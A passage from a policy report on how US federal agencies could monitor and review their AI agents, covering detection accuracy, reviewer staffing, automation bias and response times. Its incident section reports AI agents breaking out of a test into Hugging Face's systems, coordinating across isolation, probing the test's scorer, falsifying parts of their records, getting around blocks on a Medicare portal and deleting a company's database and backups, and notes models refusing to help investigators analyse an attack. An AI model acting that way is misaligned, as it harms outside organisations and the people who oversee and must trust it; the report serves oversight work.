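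Agencies can avoid some of this by checking an agent's actions against its approved purpose rather than its past behaviour. Meyer recommends giving every agent an owner, an approved purpose and defined limits on the data and systems it can use. A contracting agent, for example, has no reason to read personnel files, whatever the season or model version. This check is in effect a fixed rule, so it won't catch misuse within the approved purpose.

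### Treating agents as insiders

Insider-threat programmes seem a natural place to monitor AI agents because they already deal with people who misuse legitimate access. However, CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* apparently gives agencies no indicators of a misbehaving agent. CISA revised the guide on 9 September 2026, adding material on remote work, AI and difficult staff departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecureWorld reports that the AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, not the risk from an organisation's own agents.

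In FedScoop, Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio applies the guide more broadly, citing its emphasis on preventing the exploitation of authorised access and including agents among the identities that agencies should watch. He suggests watching for connections to unfamiliar resources, activity outside the normal workflow and attempts to reach sensitive areas. All three signs could apply to an agent as well as a person, but he offers no evidence of how often they correctly indicate a problem.

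Security executives Rex Booth of SailPoint and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that AI agents should be treated as insiders. Booth grouped them with contractors and vendors, and Haber recommended analysing their behaviour continuously, as security teams do with employees. Both companies sell products for managing insiders' access.

Insider-threat teams look for some warning signs that AI agents don't have. A grievance, money troubles or a bitter departure can give colleagues reason to look more closely at an employee. With an agent, the team can examine little besides its activity, its permissions and the people who control it. The team therefore has to rely more on detection software, which can help only if it receives the agent's logs.

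Many organisations may not have those logs. In the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency survey mentioned earlier, 44% of organisations had little or no visibility of agent activity. FedScoop doesn't report how many organisations were surveyed or how many were federal, so the figure isn't an estimate for agencies. The agency also warned that "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval, can create new routes for data to leave. An organisation that can't see an agent's activity can't build a baseline for it, so the flagging software's effective recall for that agent is zero, however good the software is.

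### What federal agencies would need to measure

OMB's maturity levels measure how many of its baseline requirements have automated alerts. To find out whether those alerts are accurate, several agencies would have to run the same trial on real AI sessions, preferably for a full year to include September and at least one model update.

Precision would be the easiest to measure. Analysts could record whether each flag caught harmful activity, correctly detected authorised activity, or was false, much as Uber's analysts do. Dividing the number of false flags by the total number of sessions would also give a good estimate of the false positive rate, because nearly all sessions are harmless.

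Recall is harder to measure. In the illustrative calculation, the first filter misses three or four harmful interactions among 34 million, so analysts would have to read about ten million unflagged interactions to expect to find one. Agencies would therefore need to plant harmful sessions without telling the analysts which ones they were. If a detector caught 90% of 400 planted sessions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Agencies would need that many sessions for each important type of harm, because a detector may be excellent at finding leaked passwords but poor at finding misused permissions.

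Planted sessions can only test for attacks that somebody thought of. The agencies should also collect every real case that came to light in another way, such as through a complaint, an appeal or an inspector general's inquiry, and check whether the software had flagged it. These cases would overrepresent harms that people notice, but they would help identify a detector that does well only on staged attacks.

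The trial could also help agencies decide how much to record. They could run detectors on the same sessions twice, once with metadata alone and once with the full text of prompts, retrieved documents and outputs. If the text added little to recall or precision, real-time detection would be hard to use as a reason for logging it, though investigators might still need it. If detectors missed nearly all planted instructions without the text, an agency that logged only metadata could not replace human approval with monitoring for agents that read outside material.

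## Whether human reviewers can keep up and judge well

A flag only helps if somebody examines it in time and judges it correctly. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, one filter raised about 34,000 flags a day across the government, and a second filter cut them to 368. Reviewers could handle that many, but studies of security analysts suggest they would misjudge a fair number.

### How many reviewers the flags would need

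The table shows how many staff agencies would need to review a given number of flags. All the inputs are illustrative. The last row uses the earlier estimate of 62,000 wrongly flagged agent sessions a day.

| Work that reaches reviewers each day | Minutes per item | Hours of work | Reviewers working eight full hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 flags from a single filter | 5 | About 2,800 | 354 |
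| 368 flags left by a second filter | 5 | 31 | 4 |
| 368 flags left by a second filter | 30 | 184 | 23 |
| 62,000 flagged agent sessions | 30 | 31,000 | 3,875 |

A reviewer may need only five minutes to see that a Social Security number in a prompt came from a bidder's own paperwork, but reading a fifty-call session and checking it against the case system could easily take thirty. Reviewers also don't spend a full eight-hour day reading flags. If they read for five hours a day, the estimate rises from 354 reviewers to about 570.

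Four reviewers would also be too few in practice, because agencies review their own flags. If 24 departments and agencies shared the 368 flags equally, each would have about 15, or little more than an hour's work. But each would still need a trained reviewer and a substitute for nights and holidays.

Prior approval takes more staff. At one minute per approval, the 2,000 consequential calls a day at the invented benefits office would occupy just over four people full time. Approving all 50,000 calls would take 104 people.

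Agencies would have to find these people while their workforces shrink, which is why Rojas called human review untenable at USDA. CISA lost at least a third of its staff to buyouts and early retirements in about a year, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

### Why a small shortage becomes a long delay

Four reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can close 384 in an eight-hour day. If 400 arrive each day, 16 are left over, and after 250 working days the backlog is 4,000 flags, or more than ten days' work. In practice, as the backlog grows, reviewers start to skim or managers close old flags unread.

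Delays also lengthen when there are just enough reviewers. Flags arrive in bursts, and an hour in which a reviewer had nothing to do in the morning can't be used for the burst in the afternoon. For one reviewer, with flags arriving at random and handling times that vary widely, queueing theory gives:

average wait = average handling time × u / (1 − u)

If each flag takes five minutes to review, the average wait before review is five minutes when flags take up half of the reviewer's time, 45 minutes when they take up 90%, and more than eight hours when they take up 99%.

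Reviewers in a team share bursts of flags, so waits are shorter, but the waits rise in the same way. On the same assumptions, four reviewers facing 368 flags a day would be busy 96% of the time, and a flag would wait 27 minutes on average. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about two minutes. An agency that hires for the average day and counts the fifth reviewer's idle time as waste will have long delays when an attack raises many flags at once.

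### How well analysts judge what they read

Security analysts call the effect of too many false alarms "alert fatigue". The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it as setting in when any of three quantities exceeds what a team can tolerate: the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, or the growth of the backlog.

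*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) examines alerts from one detection tool on a real company network over a week that included a simulated attack. Six rules produced 15,060 alerts. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken 31 analysts a 40-hour week, and the company's other tools were raising alerts too.

Analysts also make mistakes on the alerts they do examine. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, says that second-level analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. These ranges are rough, because the paper attributes them to operational data from security teams rather than its own experiment.

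At these rates, reviewers of the 368 flags would uphold 24 or 25 of the 28 true ones and wrongly uphold between 68 and 102 of the 340 false ones. Most of the cases they passed on for action would be harmless, and some would involve employees who had done nothing wrong. Nine or ten of the 34 harmful interactions that day would be missed, either because the software did not flag them or because reviewers dismissed the flags.

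More human review can lower the number of attacks an agency catches, because reviewers can dismiss correct flags. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model, which assumes that an analyst recognises 90% of the real attacks they review. When analysts could review only 12% of alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, it acted on only 0.7% of harmless events, but detection fell to 88.5%. This drop follows directly from the 90% assumption, so it isn't evidence about real analysts.

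### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. It matters for human review because reviewers usually see a flag together with a score, a summary or the agent's explanation of what it did.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's AI agent for phishing triage with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group had no help. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the agent put the emails it judged malicious at the front of their queue. A third group received the emails in that same order but was told nothing about AI.

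The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some, with plausible reasons taken from other emails. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% made the same mistake, as did 48% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysts checked emails the agent called malicious about as carefully as they would have without it, but checked those it called harmless much less carefully.

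Their trust was reasonable. Bono had told them that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and those who saw the verdicts recognised 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for those who didn't. Microsoft employs Bono and sells the agent, which is a reason for caution about the trial's favourable results, though the 46% figure is not one of them.

Other research finds smaller effects, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. However, Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work, and many still accepted the false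 reassurance even though their pay depended on accuracy.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI system's advice. They then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Reviewers can therefore err by distrusting a good flag as well as by trusting a bad summary. The low switching rates may partly reflect the fact that these participants, unlike Bono's analysts, had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

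Slowing reviewers down may not be enough to cure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of this bias in pathology, describes the existing evidence on time pressure as inconclusive. The evidence on effort seems clearer. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If federal reviewers can close a flag with one click but have to fill in a two-page form to escalate it, they will probably close some flags they would otherwise have escalated.

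None of these experiments asked people to review the transcripts of AI agents. The nearest task was reviewing phishing emails, which are much shorter than a fifty-call session. A fifth of the emails in each of Bono's queues were malicious, while only 7.5% of flags in the illustration are true even after the second filter. Reviewers who rarely see a real case may come to expect harmless ones. The planted reasons in the trial do resemble the fluent but false account that an agent may give of its work when it follows a hidden instruction. Nearly half the analysts in the trial accepted such an account.

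### A flag that reached the top of CISA

The public knows of few federal cases in which an alert about AI use led to a review. The best documented case concerns a user's behaviour rather than a model's. On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only".

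Politico's report relied on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. According to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which summarises the report, security sensors detected the uploads in August 2025, and one official said there were several alerts in the first week of that month alone. Senior DHS officials then began reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken the department's rules. The acting general counsel and the chief information officer of DHS helped assess the harm, and Gottumukkala went through the uploaded material with senior officials. He also discussed the incident with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel.

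CISA disputes part of this. Its spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited (Hansen, *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*). In a fuller version of the statement, quoted in The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, she said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under an exception that some other employees also had.

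It is unclear why alerts fired in August if he stopped in mid-July. The software may have processed the uploads weeks late, the August alerts may have concerned something else, or one of the accounts may have the date wrong. A log with the time of each upload and alert would show which explanation is right, but neither CISA nor DHS appears to have published one.

Permission to use the tool also doesn't establish permission to upload those documents. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent CISA eight questions on 5 February and asked for answers by 19 February. He wanted to know the scope of the exception, which documents were involved, what the review found, and whether anybody had asked OpenAI to remove the files. On 11 June, in a letter about a different leak, Grassley (2026) still described the matter as "allegations" and did not mention a reply.

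DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters in late February, and a senior official praised his work at CISA, Axios reported. Hours earlier, he had succeeded in removing CISA's chief information officer, with whom he had clashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The article doesn't connect either move to the ChatGPT review. The chief information officer was one of the people who had discussed the uploads with Gottumukkala, and he worked for him. Sending such a case to the parent department, as happened here, gives reviewers some independence from the person they are reviewing.

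According to the officials, the detection worked, and the alerts got far more senior attention than alerts about an ordinary employee would. The number of alerts, the time DHS took to decide and its conclusion are unknown. The reviewers could also ask the user what he had uploaded and why, whereas with an AI agent they would have to depend more on the log.

### Putting the most harmful flags first

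Reviewers who can't read everything can still read the flags in order of priority. Uetz and colleagues tested a way of ranking alerts on eight sets of them. Their method, which needs no AI model, scores each alert by its severity, its rarity and regularity, and the number and variety of other alerts affecting the same machine at around the same time. On average, a randomly chosen true alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen false one, compared with 72% when the researchers ranked alerts by severity alone.

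The method also did well on the set with the smallest share of true alerts, 44 out of 9,186. An analyst who read only the top 10% would have seen 43 of the 44 true alerts, compared with an average of 28.6 if the alerts were ranked by severity. The analyst using the method would still have read about twenty false alerts for every true one.

Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The best version of the method also waits to see which alerts follow, delaying the ranking by about half an hour. An attacker can lower the scores by spacing out the steps of an attack. AI logs pose a further difficulty because the most useful signal was several different rules firing close together, and an agent that opens one wrong case file might trigger only one rule, or none.

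Ranking flags by possible harm also requires judging what is at stake. A 2% chance that a witness's address got out may deserve attention before a 50% chance that somebody pasted a public document into the wrong tool. Uetz and colleagues did not adjust for the importance of a user or system because they considered such adjustments too subjective to test. Agencies would have to set those weights themselves, without evidence from this study that they work.

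### Letting AI do part of the review

Dave Erickson of Elastic, the logging vendor, told MeriTalk that agencies "will not have enough human eyes" to monitor every agent in high-volume work. His company is exploring higher-level agents that monitor the others. Bono's trial suggests that AI could also make human reviewers much more productive. Analysts with the AI agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, or about three times as many on more pessimistic assumptions.

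But about 83% of that gain came from a rule that analysts would not review emails the agent had judged harmless. Bono defends the rule by arguing that analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway. Yet when the agent wrongly judged a malicious email harmless, more than half the analysts who saw that verdict still caught the attack. The rule would have kept all of them from reviewing the email. When Bono assumed that the agent caught only 80% of malicious emails, the share caught overall was 70%, compared with 79% without AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size can't rule out a real loss.

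The second filter in the illustration works the same way. Each day it closes more than 33,000 flags without human review, and about three of those flags are true.

A different design leaves the decision with the analyst and automates the search for evidence. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations center, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI assistant that looks up the relevant records for an alert and drafts a report. It can read the center's systems but not change them, and it attaches screenshots so that analysts can check its findings.

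Other analysts could use the tool for the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and it saved the heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. The estimate compares measured times with analysts' recollection of how long the manual work took. The high reuse rate could mean that the drafts were good or that analysts had stopped checking them. The researchers attribute it to drafts that were easy to verify. They also cite an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

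An agency could reduce the risk by asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI system's verdict, as the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* did. That would reduce the time saved, so it probably makes most sense for flags with serious consequences.

### Testing the reviewers

With only one filter, each of the 354 reviewers would see a true flag about once every eleven working days. A reviewer who closed every flag unread would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and a manager who looked only at speed and overall accuracy would rate that reviewer highly.

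Planted test cases would expose this. If a supervisor mixed two realistic test cases into each reviewer's 96 flags a day, they would take about 2% of the reviewer's time. After fifty working days, each reviewer would have judged 100 of them. Catching 80 would indicate a true catch rate of 80%, give or take eight percentage points. Some tests should include a reassuring but false AI summary, because Bono's analysts did worst on cases like that. The agency would have to keep a separate record of which cases are tests, so that an invented disclosure never ends up in an employee's file.

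Rotation is often suggested for monotonous work, but none of the studies described here tested it. It would let reviewers recover from a dull queue and stop one person from always judging the same office. But analysts at the university relied on local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts, and a benefits specialist who moves to procurement flags every month would have little of it. Rotating people between reading flags and other work in the same agency would avoid much of this problem.

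### What random samples can and can't find

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen interactions, most of them unflagged, and find nothing harmful. If p is the true share of harmful interactions, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 interactions are harmful.

A clean sample of 3,000 interactions leaves open a harm rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. At 34 million interactions a day, that rate would mean 34,000 harmful interactions, compared with the 34 assumed in the illustration. The sample therefore provides almost no evidence about events as rare as one in a million. To lower the bound to one in a million, reviewers would need about three million clean interactions, which would take one person more than 31,000 working days at five minutes each. These figures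 assume that reviewers never miss a harmful interaction. If they miss a fifth of them, the bound from 3,000 interactions rises to about 1 in 800.

The same 3,000 interactions are enough to measure ordinary errors. If the assistant gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, reviewers should find about 60 wrong answers and could estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point.

An agency would learn more about rarer harm by having a second person re-read flags that a reviewer has closed as harmless. If reviewers dismissed 10–15% of the 28 true flags and 70–80% of the false ones, between 1% and 2% of closed flags would be mistakes. Re-reading 300 closed flags would take 25 hours and should turn up three to five mistakes, but it would reveal nothing about harm that was never flagged.

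### What agencies would have to publish

Outsiders would need at least four figures to judge whether an agency's human review works. No single figure is enough, because each can look good even when the review is working poorly.

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised, by type | The load on reviewers | A low number may mean few problems or weak detection |
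| Share examined by a person | Whether reviewers keep up | Opening a flag for ten seconds may count as examining it |
| Time from flag to decision | Whether review comes in time to limit harm | An average can hide a few serious cases that waited for weeks |
| Share upheld | How many flags reviewers thought were right | Reviewers who accept every flag produce a high share |

Agencies should report the time to decision for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, and should include unfinished cases. Otherwise, an agency could improve its figure by leaving the hardest cases open. The share of flags that reviewers uphold is easier to interpret alongside the results of planted tests. If reviewers uphold 5% of flags, most flags are probably false if the reviewers also catch 90% of planted cases, but the reviewers are probably missing real problems if they catch 40%.

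In its logging memorandum, OMB doesn't ask agencies to publish any of these figures. Agencies could publish them quarterly without helping attackers much if they kept the flagging rules and thresholds secret. Small agencies would have to combine some categories, since a report of one upheld flag in an office of twelve could identify the employee.

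## Whether review after the fact comes soon enough

After-the-fact review prevents harm only if somebody decides what a flag means and stops the agent before the harm occurs. Review is in time when:

time to flag + wait for a reviewer + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time from the first wrong step to serious harm

In the benefits example, the agent opened the wrong file at 09:02:21 and saved its draft six seconds later. If the agent had been able to send e-mail itself, the home address could have left the office before any reviewer saw a flag. Because it only saved a draft, a reviewer had until the caseworker pressed "send" to catch the mistake.

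Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long these steps take in practice, though none involved an AI system deployed by a US federal agency. In two, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and in the third, a company's agent destroyed that company's data.

### Hugging Face: an early flag and a wrong decision

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

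| Date | Event | Days from entry |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, and they advise that it need not stop | −14 |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents control an internal service, and take it offline | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
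| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out | 5 |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI leads to a new investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 10 |

Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. This happened over a weekend, so a reviewer who opened the flag on Monday morning would have been too late. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

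OpenAI, however, received its first alert two weeks before the attack. Its staff investigated, traced the activity to the test and let the test continue. After the second alert they repaired the service, and the tests restarted two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A faster alert would have made little difference if the same people had judged it the same way.

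OpenAI has since begun expecting staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, which allows about an hour in all, well under the 13 hours the agents needed. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company made that estimate after it knew what to look for, and the estimate means little unless we also know how many false alarms the system raises.

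### What the victim's logs could not show

Hugging Face detected the attack with AI software that sorts security data and looks for connected signals. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. A person spending one minute on each event would have needed over 280 hours. Most of the attackers' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a log of only successful actions would have left out most of them.

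The analysis started slowly because the commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack commands. Their safeguards didn't distinguish between an investigator and an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines. An agency that plans to use AI for urgent reviews should test beforehand whether its model will process malicious material, since a refusal during an attack adds to the delay.

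From these records, Hugging Face could reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later company timeline that also drew on agent logs retrieved from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) outside Hugging Face's systems. Even so, on 16 July Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

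In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' own messages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, couldn't see this coordination, and the attack had looked to it like a single automated campaign.

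The messages also suggested that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face's logs recorded what happened on its own machines, but the agents exchanged these messages on OpenAI's. A federal agency investigating its own AI agents would likewise need both their messages to one another and the logs of the systems they reached.

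Those messages aren't fully reliable evidence either. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some part of the record, though only on a small scale. The reviewers were also missing a small fraction of the communication, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. A review at that pace can help prevent the next incident, but an agency can't wait that long to decide whether to suspend an agent.

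### Medicare: 84 days before the government knew

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. A government agency, Services Australia, runs the portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August.

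| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| From discovery to OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| From the e-mail to confirmation of the weakness | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email. A federal agency can shorten this part of the delay without better detection software, by giving AI companies an emergency contact and having somebody read its public inbox at weekends.

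The 30 days before the e-mail had a different cause. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. During those 30 days, Services Australia couldn't look for further damage or fix the weakness because it didn't know the weakness existed.

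It is not publicly known what the portal's own logs showed, or when. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that blocks had told the agent "no" before it found a way around them. Some requests must therefore have been refused, but no public account establishes whether the portal logged them or whether they raised an alert. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail.

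The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. If the agent had obtained patient records, people could have been exposed to fraud for those 84 days without warning.

OpenAI did not find the Medicare breach until 54 days after it happened, when it was reviewing billions of past agent runs. Late review can therefore find incidents that no alert caught, but few agencies could afford a search of that size. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

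### PocketOS: nothing left to stop

A reviewer at PocketOS would have had no comparable time to act. In May, the company's agent deleted the production database and the backups, and according to the chief executive's account in IT Brew, it didn't need a user's confirmation.

Even with a perfect log and an analyst who read the flag immediately, review could only have explained the deletion after the data was gone. A confirmation step or a rule against agents deleting backups could have stopped it. A backup that the agent's credentials could not reach would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have preserved a copy, so the company would have faced an interruption instead of losing the data.

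The agents at OpenAI showed warning signs for two weeks, then took hours to do serious damage. PocketOS's agent had permission to act and made a mistaken decision, which was enough to cause harm. A single rule for all agent actions would therefore either slow down a lot of harmless work or allow some irreversible harm.

### Block, hold or allow

An agency can have software block an action, hold it until a person approves, or allow it and leave it for later review. These options draw on the forms of human involvement described earlier, but the agency chooses among them separately for each kind of action. The table gives a suggested starting point for some federal work.

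| Action by the agent | How soon harm could follow | Whether the agency can undo it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter that an official will send | Not before the official sends it | Yes | Allow, and review a sample |
| Correcting a spelling mistake in a claimant's record | Usually days or weeks | Yes, if the system keeps the old version | Allow, and review flags |
| Reducing or ending a benefit | At the next payment | The money, yes, but not an eviction that follows | Hold |
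| Sending personal data to an unfamiliar outside address | Seconds | No | Block |
| Deleting files that have a separate backup | Seconds | Yes, after an interruption | Hold |
| Deleting the only copy, or the backups | Seconds | No | Block |

Some actions are easy to undo in small numbers but not in large ones. Staff can easily restore one address that an agent changed by mistake, but if the agent makes the same mistake in 40,000 records overnight, some letters will reach strangers before anybody can restore the old addresses. An agency could allow the first 20 changes a day and hold the rest for review.

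Agencies can also delay the effects of an agent's actions, so that reviewers have time to prevent or undo harm. If deleted files stay for 30 days in a recovery folder that the agent can't empty, a reviewer has 30 days to notice the deletion. A benefits system could collect an agent's changes and apply them at night, after staff have examined the flagged ones. Outgoing e-mail could be held for ten minutes. Each delay moves some actions from "hold" to "allow", which saves reviewers' time without requiring them to work faster. But the delay has to be longer than a flag's wait and review combined. Ten minutes is too short if flags wait 27 minutes on average, as in the earlier calculation for four busy reviewers.

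Refused requests deserve more attention than agencies might give them. The Medicare agent had requests refused before it got in, and most of the actions against Hugging Face failed. A refusal does no harm, and many will come from ordinary mistakes, so an agency could let an agent continue after one refusal but suspend it after several in the same session. That rule takes few resources to run and acts within seconds, though a badly configured agent could trigger it repeatedly.

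### What a wrong block costs

Blocking looks safest until legitimate work gets caught. If p is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, H the average harm that a correct block prevents and C the average cost of a wrong one, blocking is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

The two filters in the earlier illustration left 28 true flags and 340 false ones, or about twelve legitimate actions for each harmful one. Blocking every flagged action would therefore do more good than harm only if a correct block prevented more than twelve times as much harm as a wrong block caused.

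Blocking flagged outgoing e-mails is easily justified, even if twelve are blocked wrongly for each disclosure prevented. If each wrong block takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time, the office loses about two hours to keep, for example, a witness's address private. Blocking benefit payments is harder to justify, because twelve claimants might go without rent money so that the agency could stop one improper payment, which it might have recovered later anyway. Holding the payments for a few hours would do claimants much less harm, provided that somebody reviews them the same day.

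Software can also select which actions to hold. In one mode that OpenAI offers customers, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In the company's preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic's similar check wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, the hypothetical benefits office would mistakenly hold about eight of its 2,000 consequential calls a day. Reviewing those eight at ten minutes each would take 80 minutes of staff time, while approving all 2,000 at a minute each would take more than 33 hours.

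The saving is large, but the same check missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's own test, and far more in the outside stress test. Missing a spelling correction hardly matters, but a single missed deletion could repeat what happened at PocketOS. The office should therefore hold or block deletions regardless of the check's result.

### The times that agencies would need to record

To learn how much they can safely leave to later review, agencies would need to know when five events happened in each incident: the agent's first step outside its task, the first irreversible harm, the alert, the reviewer's decision, and the agent's loss of access. They could then calculate, for each kind of action, how often the agent lost access before the harm happened. OMB's maturity levels don't measure how quickly anyone acts on an alert.

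Agencies should record review times for nights, weekends and holidays separately. If reviewers usually decide in 20 minutes but take two days at weekends, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would succeed on a Saturday.

An average alert time makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out incidents that triggered no alert. The Medicare breach would not appear in an average based on Services Australia's own alerts, since the agency learned of it from an e-mail. Agencies should therefore include incidents that outsiders report, and count the full delay before they learned of them.

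Real incidents will probably be too rare to provide enough data, so agencies would also have to stage harmless ones at random times. If reviewers stopped the agent in time in all 59 of 59 staged cases, the agency could say with 95% confidence that they would succeed at least 95% of the time in cases of that kind. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 cases without a failure. Even 99% may be too low when the agent could delete the only copy of a database, and blocking that action would do little harm because an agent seldom has a good reason to take it.

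Agencies could pool their results, since one agency might see only a few incidents a year. METR has counted 44 incidents of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests and falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically. A federal register could track incidents involving agencies' own agents, and it would be more useful for judging whether review comes soon enough if it included the five times.

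The agency also has to measure how long it takes to undo an action. Staff can restore a benefit record in a minute, but the claimant may wait until the next payment date for the money. If that wait is regularly longer than claimants can manage without the benefit, the agency should treat benefit reductions as irreversible and hold them for approval.

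## Who holds the logs, how long they are kept and who may read them

A log detailed enough for a reviewer to see what an agent did will also contain claimants' addresses, bidders' prices and employees' half-formed ideas. The agency has to decide how long to keep the log and who can read it, and its AI vendor may also hold a copy. Records law, security policy, privacy law and contracts each govern part of this, and each agency has to work out for itself how they apply together.

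### When an interaction becomes a federal record

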